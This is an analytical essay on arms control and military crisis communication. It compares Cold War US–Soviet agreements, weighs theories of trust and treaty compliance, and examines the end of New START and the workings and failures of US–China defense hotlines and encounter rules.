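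The sociologist Amitai Etzioni thought Kennedy had come close to trying it. In *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), he examined the months after Kennedy's speech at American University on 10 June 1963. Kennedy announced in the speech that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries also refrained. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and Khrushchev welcomed it and said he was halting production of strategic bombers. The Soviet Union stopped opposing the sending of UN observers to Yemen, and the United States stopped opposing full status for Hungary's delegation at the UN. The hotline agreement and the test ban followed that summer, and in October Kennedy approved sales of American wheat to the Soviet Union.

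The order of events weakens the case. Moscow had accepted the hotline in April, two months before the speech, and the West had offered a partial test ban the previous August. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, which could explain both the speech and the response to it. The early concessions also gave up little, because the United States had finished a large series of atmospheric tests in 1962 and could continue testing underground.

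A general problem with Osgood's method is that a step small enough to be safe is also easy for a hostile state to copy. When Yoder and Haynes set the first-round stakes at their lowest, fewer than 60 percent of the players who cooperated were trustworthy, compared with nearly 85 percent at the highest stakes. Small steps may still be worthwhile, since they can start a conversation or give a cautious government political cover for a larger concession. The 1963 exchanges probably improved the mood in which Harriman negotiated in Moscow, but they are weak evidence that concessions changed what either government believed about the other's intentions.

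### Missed opportunities

If reassurance is possible but difficult, the superpowers may have failed to reach agreements they both wanted, as the political scientist Deborah Welch Larson argues in *Anatomy of Mistrust* (1997). She counts a failure as a missed opportunity only if both sides wanted an agreement and a modest change in events would have been enough to produce one. She blames mistrust for several such failures, and gives weight to psychology as well as to conflicting interests, because people who expect hostility tend to see a friendly gesture as a trick.

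One of her cases is the period after Stalin's death in March 1953. The new Soviet leaders said they could settle any dispute with the United States peacefully. Eisenhower answered in April that he wanted deeds, such as an armistice in Korea and a treaty ending the occupation of Austria. The armistice came in July, but Eisenhower did not meet the Soviet leaders until the Geneva summit in 1955, after they had agreed to withdraw their troops from Austria. That concession was a costly signal in Kydd's sense, and it made the summit possible.

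It is very hard to show that both sides wanted the same agreement. In June 1953 Soviet troops crushed an uprising in East Germany, and the leaders in Moscow were soon fighting over who would succeed Stalin, so they may not have had a settled position for Washington to test. If Sergei Khrushchev is right, his father understood the 1955 Open Skies offer well enough and refused it to hide Soviet weakness, rather than out of mistrust.

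Mistrust can also be correct. Kydd concludes in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) that the Cold War began mainly because the United States had good reason to be suspicious. He finds it less convincing that two peaceful powers tragically misunderstood each other. Larson's argument is strongest where records from both capitals show that the two governments wanted compatible terms. Without such records, what looks like a missed opportunity may not have been one.

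### Trust between leaders

Axelrod, Coe and Vaynman, and Kydd treat each state as a single calculating player. Nicholas Wheeler and his co-authors study individual leaders and what they come to believe about one another. They treat a leader's willingness to accept vulnerability as the main sign of trust. They also separate trust in another leader's intentions from trust in that leader's ability to deliver, since an honest president may still lose a vote in the Senate.

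Vincent Keating and Jan Ruzicka dispute this definition. They argue that people who really trust each other hardly notice the risk, so a leader who knowingly makes himself vulnerable does not yet have a trusting relationship. Wheeler and colleagues accept that this may describe old allies such as Britain and the United States, but think that enemies who are just beginning to trust each other feel the danger and go ahead anyway.

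Their account begins with empathy. A leader has to see that his own weapons may frighten the other side, even if he thinks of them as defensive. Gorbachev and his advisers recognized that Soviet forces in Europe, equipped for an offensive, gave NATO good reason to worry. Before the Reykjavik summit he told colleagues that the Americans would never accept proposals that weakened their security. The American officials who treated Soviet compliance as a disguise lacked this empathy. In Kydd's terms, they believed that untrustworthy states were as likely to comply as trustworthy ones, so they could learn nothing from compliance. A belief of 0.30 would stay at 0.30 however many treaties Moscow kept.

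Empathy alone did not make concessions safe, since the United States might have exploited them. Wheeler and colleagues think Gorbachev was willing to take that risk because he personally trusted Reagan. Greiner goes further, claiming in *The INF Treaty in Perspective* that the missiles would never have left Europe if the two men had not come to trust each other. Forsberg (1999) argues in *Power, interests and trust* that the end of the Cold War as a whole can be told as a story of growing trust.

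Coe and Vaynman attribute the same decision to both governments coming to see inspection as less dangerous than they had thought. Their explanation does not rely on Gorbachev's opinion of Reagan. They cite memoirs and Politburo records in which Soviet political leaders concluded that military secrecy mostly hid waste and incompetence, so inspectors might embarrass the generals but would hardly affect the balance of power. American negotiators found a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

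These explanations are compatible, because the danger of revealing a secret depends both on what the secret is worth and on how likely the other side is to use it. But if the secrets were worth little, Gorbachev needed little trust to reveal them. Wheeler and colleagues hold that vulnerability has no objective measure, and they judge it by whether a leader feels exposed. This makes their theory hard to disprove, since a leader who felt exposed but risked little would still count as trusting.

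Personal trust is also short-lived when leaders leave office. Vice President Bush had confided in Gorbachev on the way to the airport in December 1987. But when he became president in January 1989, he ordered a long review of policy towards the Soviet Union, and the talks on strategic weapons did not resume until June.

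## What the Cold War agreements had in common and where they differed

A comparison of six agreements shows which conditions all the successful ones shared and which only some had. Trust between Gorbachev and Reagan may help explain the INF Treaty, but nobody claims that the leaders who set up the hotline eight months after the Cuban missile crisis trusted each other.

### Six agreements compared

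| Agreement | Shared interest | What it restrained | How each side checked | Loss if the other cheated | Relations at signing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | No war through misunderstanding | Nothing | No check | A false message in a crisis | Still tense after Cuba | Both sides used it in later crises |
| Test ban, 1963 | Less fallout | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Its own instruments | Some extra weapons data | Starting to thaw | No signatory of 1963 tested in the open air again |
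| Biological weapons treaty, 1972 | No new weapon of mass killing | Development, production and stocks | No check | A hidden arsenal, which nuclear weapons could still deter | Détente | The Soviet Union cheated for most of two decades |
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | No accidental clash between fleets | Mock attacks and dangerous manoeuvres | Crews on the spot, yearly reviews | A damaged ship, perhaps deaths | Détente | Fewer incidents; reviews continued through the 1980s |
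| SALT I, 1972 | No costly race in missiles and missile defenses | Launchers and defensive sites | Satellites, a joint commission | A head start in the race, later a weaker deterrent | Détente | Launchers frozen, warheads multiplied; the ABM Treaty ended in 2002 |
| INF, 1987 | No missiles minutes from their targets | All ground-launched missiles of 500–5,500 km | Inspectors, data exchanges, satellites | A few missiles on top of thousands | Improving, still suspicious | 2,692 missiles destroyed; the treaty ended in 2019 |

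Leaving aside the biological weapons treaty, which the Soviet Union broke from the start, the agreements had two things in common. Both governments preferred mutual restraint to no restraint on what the agreement covered, and each could survive the other's cheating long enough to respond.

The other conditions varied. The superpowers were close to parity in long-range missiles when they signed SALT, but in 1963 the United States was far ahead. Only the INF Treaty allowed each side to inspect the other's bases and factories. Relations were fairly good in 1972 and poor in early 1963. Legal force was not always necessary, since both governments largely observed the SALT II limits until 1986 even though the treaty was never ratified.

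### Monitoring and the cost of being cheated

In general, the more a state stood to lose from the other side's cheating, the more monitoring it needed. A lie over the hotline might mislead a leader for a few hours, and neither government asked for a way to detect one. A mock attack could sink a ship, but the crew would see the attack themselves. A hidden missile force could eventually have weakened America's ability to retaliate, so the United States wanted SALT to include satellite monitoring, a ban on concealment and a commission to hear complaints.

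The INF Treaty doesn't quite fit this pattern. A few hidden SS-20s would have done the United States little harm, yet the treaty had by far the most intrusive inspections, because an SS-20 on a truck was much easier to hide than a silo. The monitoring a state needed therefore depended on how easily the other side could hide the weapon as well as on the damage it could do.

American officials could sign the biological weapons treaty without inspectors because they expected to lose little if Moscow cheated. But Soviet scientists and officers expected large gains from cheating and a low risk of discovery. A small potential loss can justify signing an unverified treaty, but it gives the other side no reason to comply.

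### Would they have done it anyway?

In the early 1990s, scholars including Abram and Antonia Chayes argued that states usually keep their treaties without any threat of punishment. They attributed most violations to ambiguous wording, limited capacity or changed circumstances, and thought talking was the best way to deal with them. The Standing Consultative Commission's early record supports this, since Soviet explanations or changes of practice settled several American complaints.

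Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that a high rate of compliance proves little, because governments choose which treaties to sign. They compare this to a school orchestra that makes no more mistakes than before when its rehearsals are cut. The orchestra may have switched to easier music, so its record doesn't show that the cuts were harmless.

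They measure a treaty's difficulty by its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They illustrate this with a model of two countries that start with tariffs of 100 percent and value the next period at 95 percent of the present one. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Threatening to suspend the treaty for two periods is enough to enforce a 5 percent cut, but even threatening to end it permanently cannot enforce a cut of more than about 37 percent.

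By this measure, SALT was shallow. The Interim Agreement froze land-based launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those it had started. Downs and colleagues calculate that SALT II would have let the number of land-based missiles with several warheads grow by 40 percent by 1985. The total number of nuclear weapons could have grown by 50 to 70 percent.

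They concede that the INF Treaty and START, which cut strategic warheads by about 40 percent, made deeper cuts. But they doubt that these treaties show what arms control can achieve without enforcement, because the Soviet political system that had built the weapons was disappearing. They point out that nobody would measure NATO's achievements by comparing Germany's behaviour during the Second World War with its behaviour afterwards.

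Their argument works well against SALT but less well against the test ban. Both superpowers had resumed atmospheric testing in 1961 and 1962, so they would probably have done so again without a treaty. France and China refused to sign, and France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980, although as newer nuclear powers they had more to learn from it. The INF Treaty also made the Soviet army give up missiles it wanted to keep, and Gorbachev had little reason to scrap his missiles in Europe without getting the American ones removed. Even a shallow limit can be useful, because each side's planners can expect the other to stay within it instead of guessing at the worst case.

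Downs and colleagues are more persuasive about enforcement. They argue that a punishment must harm the violator at least as much as the violation benefited it, and that deeper treaties therefore need heavier punishments. Their main arms control example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which they consider the most ambitious arms agreement ever made and the one with the most violations. Two American aircraft carriers displaced about 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20 percent. The United States missed most of the Japanese violations and, for domestic political reasons, did little about those it knew of.

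Moscow agreed to dismantle the disputed Krasnoyarsk radar only when the United States was withholding a treaty that Gorbachev wanted.

### Gray's paradox

Colin Gray, a British-American strategist, argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control has never worked and never can. According to his "arms control paradox", the more two countries want to fight each other, the less interest they have in limiting their weapons. Sibylle Bauer, who thinks arms control is still useful, sums up his position as "impossible when needed and not necessary when possible".

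American sceptics still make this case. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that Americans tend to assume, wrongly, that patient reasoning can overcome fundamental disagreements. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), where he is vice president, contends that Washington also becomes so attached to the arms control process that it hesitates to act on violations. The slow American response to the SS-19 fits that description, but the United States refused to conclude START while the Krasnoyarsk radar stood and withdrew from the INF Treaty over the 9M729.

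Gray's paradox assumes that governments go to war because they want to. Schelling and Halperin were at least as worried about a war that neither side wanted, and that danger may be greatest when relations are worst. The superpowers agreed on the hotline soon after they had nearly gone to war, and their navies kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. An analysis in War on the Rocks, an online defense magazine, includes cases beyond the US–Russian ones and also finds that arms control is possible in both tense and calmer periods. But it adds that mutual interest may not be enough if the two sides cannot balance transparency against secrecy.

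Gray's argument is stronger for large reductions. The INF Treaty and START came only as the Cold War was ending, when the two governments had less reason to fear each other. Agreements reached when relations were worse mostly reduced the risk of accidents or capped weapons at levels both sides could accept.

### Treaties as a way to compete

Governments may also sign treaties to gain an advantage over their rivals. John Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) connects the aims of arms control to different beliefs about what causes war. People who blame arms industries and military culture want disarmament. Those who blame weapons that reward striking first want stability, which means limiting those weapons and keeping weapons that can survive an attack. Others blame aggressive states and want arms control to preserve a military advantage over them.

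A government can seek advantage openly by setting a lower limit for its rival, as Britain and the United States did between the world wars when they held Japan's navy to six tons for every ten of theirs. A government can also propose equal limits on a technology that would help its rival more. Maurer argues that the ABM Treaty served all three aims at different times, which helped it win support from people who disagreed about almost everything else. Brendan Green, in *The Revolution That Failed* (2020), similarly argues that the United States used arms control to steer the nuclear competition towards quality, where it expected to win.

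American officials did protect their own advantages, keeping limits on multiple warheads out of SALT and fixed distances out of the naval rules.

But neither government would have signed a treaty that plainly helped only the other. Both can expect to gain from the same treaty, and one of them can be wrong, as the United States was about its lead in multiple warheads. The wish to compete is a good explanation of what each government kept out of the agreements, but a weaker explanation of why both signed them.

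### Talks that failed

All six agreements also came from talks that succeeded. Coe and Vaynman call arms control "exceedingly rare historically", and scholars have studied failed talks less than successful ones. If many failed talks also involved a shared interest and a tolerable risk of cheating, these conditions cannot explain the successes.

The better-known US–Soviet failures provide a partial check, since each lacked at least one of the two conditions. The United States did not want a ban on testing multiple-warhead missiles, the Open Skies proposal would have exposed Soviet weakness, and the negotiators of a complete test ban could not agree on how much risk of cheating was acceptable.

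That is encouraging, but these talks are well known because they went far enough to leave records. For many weapons, governments never made a proposal. Officials who dropped an idea because they expected a refusal would have left little record of it.

### New START expires, February 2026

The United States and Russia signed New START, the last treaty to limit their long-range nuclear forces, in April 2010. According to The Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026), it allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. The treaty permitted only one extension, which Presidents Biden and Putin used in 2021.

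In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. He said Moscow could not allow American inspections of its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies were openly seeking Russia's defeat in Ukraine, as Republic World's *Trump Rejects Putin's Proposal to Continue Nuclear Limits After New Start Expiry* (2026) reports. The inspection rules had not changed, but the inspectors now came from a country arming Russia's enemy, so the same access looked more dangerous.

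Putin later offered to keep to the limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same, but President Trump turned him down when it ended on 5 February 2026. Trump called New START "badly negotiated" and "grossly violated", and proposed a modernized treaty instead (The Independent, *Trump rejects Putin's offer to extend New START nuclear treaty*). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, but neither government had published one. In October the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called the absence of a treaty "extremely dangerous" (VietNamNet, *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*).

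The two countries may still have preferred mutual limits to none. Russia said it did, and a cap would have spared both the cost of a buildup. But New START limited only American and Russian forces, and Washington now had to consider China's as well. China had about 600 warheads, and the Pentagon expected it to have 1,000 by 2030. Trump wanted China in the next treaty, but China refused to join until the United States and Russia had made large cuts.

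### The Shenzhen summit, November 2026

Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, in the first summit of the three countries' leaders. Their joint text, reprinted in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four short points, and only the last concerns nuclear weapons. That point repeats Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 Geneva statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". It also promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but includes no limits, timetable or monitoring.

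Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, said in AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* that the meeting could at best begin a process leading to sustained talks. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports that Xi also proposed regular high-level exchanges and a way for the three governments to communicate in a crisis.

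A crisis link would be easier to keep than a new set of limits. The hotline, the test ban and the naval rules all outlived the Soviet Union, because Washington and Moscow still have reason to avoid an accidental war, radioactive fallout and collisions between their ships. The ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and New START each depended on a particular balance of weapons, and lost American support as other countries' missiles began to matter more. New START was even easier to lose because, after its only extension, it would end on a fixed date without either government withdrawing, unless they agreed on a replacement.

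## The US–China defense telephone link

The United States and China set up an emergency telephone line between their presidents in 1998 and another between their defense ministries in 2008. In several crises since then, American officials have tried to reach their Chinese counterparts and got no answer. Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy in the Biden White House, said in 2021 that the hotlines had rung "kind of endlessly in empty rooms".

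### The lines that exist

The US and China began discussing a telephone line between their leaders after a 1996 military confrontation in the Taiwan Strait, as Freeman and McFarland recount in *Seatbelts for Speeders* (2026). In April 1998 the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, and the Chinese foreign minister, Tang Jiaxuan, announced a secure telephone link between the two presidents. After India tested nuclear weapons the following month, President Clinton used the link to ask Jiang Zemin to help dissuade Pakistan from doing the same.

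The defense line took longer. American officials proposed it in the early 2000s, and President George W. Bush raised it with Hu Jintao in September 2007, according to Patterson's *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries*. A transcript published by the USC US-China Institute shows that in November, with US Defense Secretary Robert Gates beside him, the Chinese defense minister announced that the two countries had agreed to establish it. They concluded the formal agreement in February 2008. *Gates Tests Phone Connection with China* (Baker 2008) reports that Gates made the first call in April and congratulated a new Chinese minister, Liang Guanglie, on his promotion.

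In 2015 the two countries added video to the line. High-level calls rose from two in 2017 to three in 2018, six in 2019 and seven in 2020, according to Pentagon figures collected in International Crisis Group's *Risky Competition* (2022). Most of these calls were routine.

### How a call is arranged

The rules for using the line in a crisis are in an annex of 2015, which the USC US-China Institute has published. A call normally takes three steps:

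1. The side that wants to talk sends a written proposal 48 hours ahead, with the names of both officials, the reason for the call and two possible times.
2. The other side answers yes or no in writing within 24 hours.
3. The two sides settle who will speak and when, and preferably complete the call within 48 hours of the proposal.

In a crisis, either side may request a call without advance notice, and the other may offer a stand-in if the intended official is unavailable. The annex sets no shorter deadline for answering these requests, and the arrangement is voluntary. A request to China goes first to an office of the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the armed forces, and that office must approve it before the intended official can talk.

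The Moscow line has worked continuously since 1963, and either side can send a message on it without the other's permission. When Johnson wanted to tell Kosygin in June 1967 why American planes were flying towards the *Liberty*, he sent the explanation. On the defense telephone link, if the other side refuses a call, the caller can't deliver an explanation or get a reply. The written request for a call must give a reason, which conveys some information, but it is a poor way to explain where a squadron is going. The link is also slower. On 10 June 1967 Johnson and Kosygin exchanged all their messages in a little over three hours, while under the 2015 rules China could take a full day to decline a call.

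### Answered and unanswered calls

| Event | What the Americans tried | Chinese response |
|---|---|---|
| US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999 | Clinton asked to speak to Jiang | Jiang took the call a week later |
| Collision near Hainan, 2001 | The US embassy telephoned the foreign ministry | No answer for about 12 hours |
| Chinese seizure of a US underwater drone, 2016 | Radio calls to the Chinese ship; the defense link apparently not used | The ship acknowledged the calls, then ignored them |
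| Chinese fear of a US attack, 2020 | Calls on the defense link | Accepted |
| Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, 2022 | The defense secretary and the top US officer sought their counterparts | Neither got through |
| US shooting down of a Chinese balloon, 2023 | The defense secretary asked for a call on the link | Refused |

On Sunday 1 April 2001, an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided about 70 miles off the Chinese coast. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on the island of Hainan. Joseph Prueher, the US ambassador and a retired admiral, went to the embassy to call the foreign ministry. In The Wire China's *Eleven Days Part I*, he recalls that the ministry was not accepting calls, while ADST's *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016), an embassy oral history, describes the ministry as empty at eight that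 morning. Crisis Group and Freeman and McFarland say the silence lasted 12 hours, but Morris and Marcrum (2022), in *Another "Hotline" with China Isn't the Answer*, say 24. Even Colin Powell, the secretary of state, had trouble reaching anyone important, according to Time's *Regret May Not Be Good Enough*. Prueher then complained publicly that China had held the crew for more than 32 hours without explanation, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Waiting game for US plane*.

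Neither president used the leaders' line during the EP-3 crisis, and the defense link did not exist yet. Writers often cite the case as proof that hotlines with China fail, but it was ordinary diplomatic contact that failed. Chinese diplomats may have had little to tell the Americans. The embassy learned that week how badly Beijing and Hainan communicated. Mulvenon writes in *Civil-Military Relations and the EP-3 Crisis* that most analysts thought the Chinese military controlled what the leadership knew about the collision, which left the foreign ministry little room to negotiate. China issued its first statement at about the time of its first meeting with the Americans, so its leaders had probably fixed their position before they heard the American account.

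The defense link worked in the autumn of 2020, when officials in Beijing believed the United States might attack Chinese outposts in the South China Sea before the presidential election. General Mark Milley, the top American military officer, and Chad Sbragia, the Pentagon official responsible for China, called their Chinese counterparts to say no attack was coming. Sbragia says the Chinese told the Americans this information was extremely important.

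In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Beijing then stopped calls between regional commanders, annual talks on defense policy and meetings on safety at sea, according to South China Morning Post's *US-China defence dialogues restored but unlikely to resolve disputes*. The two defense ministers still talked that November, so Defense News' *US restarts third set of military-to-military talks with China* (2024) goes too far in describing this as the end of all military contact.

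On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese high-altitude balloon that had crossed the United States. Lloyd Austin, the defense secretary, asked for a call on the defense link, and China refused. American officials had understood that the link was for this kind of event.

### Restored contacts, 2023–2026

President Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco in November 2023 and agreed to resume military talks. In December General CQ Brown, Milley's successor, spoke to his Chinese counterpart by video, and the policy talks and maritime meetings had resumed by April 2024. The Arms Control Association's *China, U.S. Restore Military Communications* quotes a Chinese spokesman as saying that further progress should rest on "equality and respect".

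The first call between theater commanders after the suspension came in September 2024, when Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Indo-Pacific, spoke by video to the head of China's Southern Theater Command, which covers the South China Sea. The two militaries then held no talks at that level until Paparo met General Yang Zhibin, the commander responsible for the Taiwan Strait, in Canada around the end of August 2026. The Watch, a defense magazine, judged that the talks of 2024 and 2025 had produced no reliable crisis link.

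On 26 September 2026, after Xi's state visit to Washington, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two militaries would soon sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention. UDN's *中美軍方將速簽備忘錄 溝通預防危機* noted that the White House left the memorandum off its own list of results. Beijing did not explain whether the memorandum would create a new hotline or only new procedures for existing ones.

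Officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication. They talked about additional channels and how to communicate quickly, according to the Pentagon statement reported in Diário de Notícias' *China e EUA acordam reforçar comunicação militar para reduzir riscos de conflito*. The newspaper calls this the working group's first meeting, but the Chinese defense ministry counts it as the fourth, according to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper. The Chinese count is more credible because a Pentagon release reposted by Defense-Aerospace shows that a group with almost the same name first met in October 2020.

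Washington seems to be holding up the memorandum. World Journal's *防台海擦槍走火？*, relaying unnamed sources cited by the South China Morning Post, reports that Beijing wants to finish it while the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagree about what it should cover. It was still unsigned in early December, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). A Chinese analyst quoted by World Journal said the working group was too junior, and the existing arrangements too limited, for a crisis over Taiwan or nuclear weapons.

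### China's stated reasons

Chinese officials have usually blamed American conduct for their refusals. They said Pelosi's visit showed support for Taiwanese independence. After the balloon incident, the defense ministry said Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation. When Li Shangfu, whom the United States had sanctioned, became defense minister in March 2023, Beijing said formal meetings were impossible until Washington lifted the sanctions. Washington replied that they did not prevent a meeting.

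Disagreements over rank have also delayed contact. In 2021 the Pentagon asked for Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin to speak to General Xu Qiliang, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, because Xu outranked the defense minister and stood in the chain of command. The request made practical sense, since in a crisis Austin would have wanted to speak to someone who could give orders. But China had already proposed the minister and took the request as an insult. Partly because of this dispute, Austin had no contact with a Chinese counterpart until April 2022, more than a year after he took office.

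When reporters asked in 2021 whether China wanted another hotline, its foreign ministry said that hotlines already existed. Chinese officials also say that Washington should first deal with the root of the tension, by which they mean its refusal to accept China's political system and "core interests". But Chinese experts told Crisis Group that Beijing would answer in a "real crisis". The events of 2020 support this, since Chinese leaders took the calls when they thought an attack might be close. The United States still can't be sure that Beijing will see the next emergency the same way, because Americans thought the link was meant for incidents just like the balloon.

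### Outside explanations

Many foreign specialists start with how China makes decisions. Officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) are not allowed to say anything until the top leadership has chosen a response, and an official who spoke to a foreign government on his own could face charges of foreign influence. This explains the silence of 2001 well, but not February 2023, when Beijing decided to refuse, or the fifteen months of suspended meetings after Pelosi's visit. A hotline can also be useful under central control. Soviet leaders had to agree on their messages in June 1967, and they still used the line.

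Silence may also be deliberate. Yao Yunzhu, a Chinese scholar of military relations, described cancelled meetings as "a low-cost but highly indicative policy tool". Morris and Marcrum find a similar attitude in the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, in which PLA authors advise officers to balance "concealed intentions" against the need to inform the other side, and to choose when and how much to release. Morris and Marcrum conclude that Beijing stalls while it improves its bargaining position. In Crisis Group's milder reading, Chinese officials may think that whoever calls first accepts blame. Both readings could be right, and Washington would have difficulty telling them apart.

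Freeman and McFarland's explanation, which they put in their title, is that Beijing sees hotlines as seatbelts for speeders. American ships and aircraft patrol close to China, and China wants them to leave. If a reliable line makes a collision less dangerous, the United States has one less reason to stay away. Chinese defense officials have questioned why Washington wants more hotlines while it sends more forces to Asia. According to Anadolu's *Chinese, US militaries hold talks to 'avoid miscalculation'* (2026), the Chinese military welcomed renewed talks in June 2026 but again condemned "close-in reconnaissance".

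China has signed several agreements and in 2026 was pressing for another, although the preceding discussion alone would suggest that it would sign none. Freeman and McFarland argue that Beijing values the negotiations as a way to repair relations after a crisis, and values the resulting lines much less. The dates fit this explanation, since the 1998 line followed the Taiwan Strait confrontation and the 2020 working group followed a year of quarrels over COVID-19, journalists and consulates.

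Hu Bo of Peking University points instead to military power. He argues that the two superpowers were balanced, while China is the weaker side and cannot risk being as open as the United States. But the Soviet Union was also the weaker side when it accepted the hotline. The Cuban missile crisis had pushed it to do so, and some analysts think only a similar scare would change Chinese habits.

### What better technology could fix

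In none of these accounts was the equipment the problem. The link carried calls in 2020 and could presumably have carried Austin's in 2023. The video added in 2015 let the Americans see a counterpart who had agreed to a call, but it did nothing to secure that agreement.

A text line might do more. Christian Ruhl, a specialist in global risks whose proposal Freeman and McFarland describe, suggests a system that lets the receiving side acknowledge a message without formally replying. A junior officer on duty could confirm that the warning had arrived while leaders decided how to answer, which would ease the problem of slow decisions. Silence would also do less harm, because Beijing would have the American explanation even if it withheld a reply. But China would first have to agree to staff the terminal day and night, and it could stop doing so in protest, just as it has stopped meetings.

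No equipment would remove China's objection to American patrols, and a line that worked better would strengthen it. Crisis Group therefore recommends modest changes, such as shorter notice periods for calls. Morris and Marcrum oppose another hotline because it would raise false hopes. They want Washington to decide in advance which agency will speak for it in a crisis, and to use crisis messages to show resolve. Choosing the agency in advance is sensible whatever Beijing does, but using messages to show resolve could confirm the Chinese suspicion that Americans want these lines to apply pressure.

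According to an analysis in War on the Rocks, leaders, their personal representatives and ambassadors did much to calm past crises, usually without a formal channel. In the 1950s, when the US and Chinese governments did not recognize each other, they began regular talks that lasted until Henry Kissinger went to China in 1971. Freeman and McFarland want similar low-profile meetings now, along with more unofficial contact between retired officers and scholars. Such contacts helped in 2020, when unofficial go-betweens told the Pentagon that Beijing feared an attack. Without them, Milley and Sbragia might not have known they needed to call.

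## US–China rules for ships and aircraft

Rules for captains and pilots might prevent the collisions that a telephone link can help manage afterward. The United States and China signed an agreement to hold talks in 1998 and joined other Pacific navies in a voluntary code in April 2014. That November they wrote bilateral rules of behavior, which they extended to encounters between aircraft in 2015. All of these are weaker than the US–Soviet agreement of 1972, and they have not stopped dangerous encounters.

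### An agreement to talk, 1998

On 19 January 1998 the two defense ministers signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in Beijing. William Cohen, the US defense secretary, called it the first institutional agreement between the two militaries. The text (U.S. Department of Defense, *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety*) provides for an annual meeting of two or three days, working groups of specialists, and special meetings if both sides want them. It contains no rules of conduct, and lists avoiding accidents and communicating when ships meet only as suggested topics for discussion. Both sides must approve each agenda item, they keep the details of the talks confidential, and either can leave on three months' notice.

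The United States also wanted to use the meetings to narrow its disagreement with China over the law of the sea, according to UNCLOS Debate's *U.S. and China have established a bilateral forum to resolve differences*. Mark Valencia, a maritime policy analyst, wrote in The Diplomat (2014) that 16 years of meetings had been relatively fruitless because the two sides argued from different principles and talked past each other.

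### The code and the bilateral rules, 2014

New Zealand first proposed the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea in 1994. In 2012 China objected to it partly because the word "code" sounded legally binding, according to IDSA, an Indian research institute. The Western Pacific Naval Symposium, a regular meeting of the region's navies, adopted the code in the Chinese port of Qingdao on 22 April 2014. Under its terms, navies adopt it on a "voluntary and non-binding basis" (Beijing Review, 2014).

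The code calls for ships to keep a safe speed and distance, stay clear of the other side's formations, and avoid aiming guns, missiles or targeting radars (Zhou 2014, *Avoiding Incidents at Sea*). A draft that Reuters obtained also included a list of English phrases and a system of green, yellow and red flares for crews to use, according to the shipping news site gCaptain.

According to a press summary published by U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, China had long refused a bilateral agreement on military encounters because it would imply that the two countries were enemies like the United States and the Soviet Union. Then, in August 2014, a Chinese fighter flew within 50 feet of an American patrol plane about 135 miles east of Hainan. The Chinese pilot climbed in front of the plane to show the weapons under his wings. Officials negotiated for eight weeks, holding five weeklong meetings, according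 to *When Eagle Meets Dragon*, and the two defense ministries signed the rules on 10 November. They also signed a memorandum on notifying each other of major military activities, according to The National Interest's *MOUs*.

The bilateral rules mostly repeat the international collision regulations and the code. They are not legally binding, and either side can abandon them. Valencia thought the biggest loophole was a clause that makes the rules "without prejudice" to either government's policy on military activity off China's coast, which caused most of the encounters.

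### The air annex, 2015

The first version of the rules did not cover encounters between aircraft. The two sides added an annex on these in September 2015, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2015). Under the annex, a pilot who intercepts another aircraft should keep a safe distance, and the pilot of the intercepted aircraft should avoid reckless manoeuvres. Crews should also avoid uncivil language. But The Diplomat (2015) points out that they need follow the rules only "to the extent practicable when compatible with mission requirements". A pilot whose mission is to drive away a surveillance plane could claim this exception.

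The American lawyers Kraska and Pedrozo argue in *The US-China Arrangement for Air-to-Air Encounters Weakens International Law* that the annex is worse than having no annex. Both countries already have a legal duty to fly with due regard for other aircraft, and the annex restates it as something they "should" do. It also lets each side apply its own rules on safe separation, although the lawyers consider China's rules unlawful. They object to the clause on reckless manoeuvres by intercepted aircraft as well, because China claimed after the 2001 collision that the slow American plane had veered into the Chinese fighter.

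The wording is weak, but a voluntary text can't cancel a treaty obligation. "Due regard" is also vague about who must do what, whereas the annex makes the intercepting pilot responsible for keeping a safe distance. That should favour the United States, since Chinese fighters usually intercept US surveillance planes rather than the reverse.

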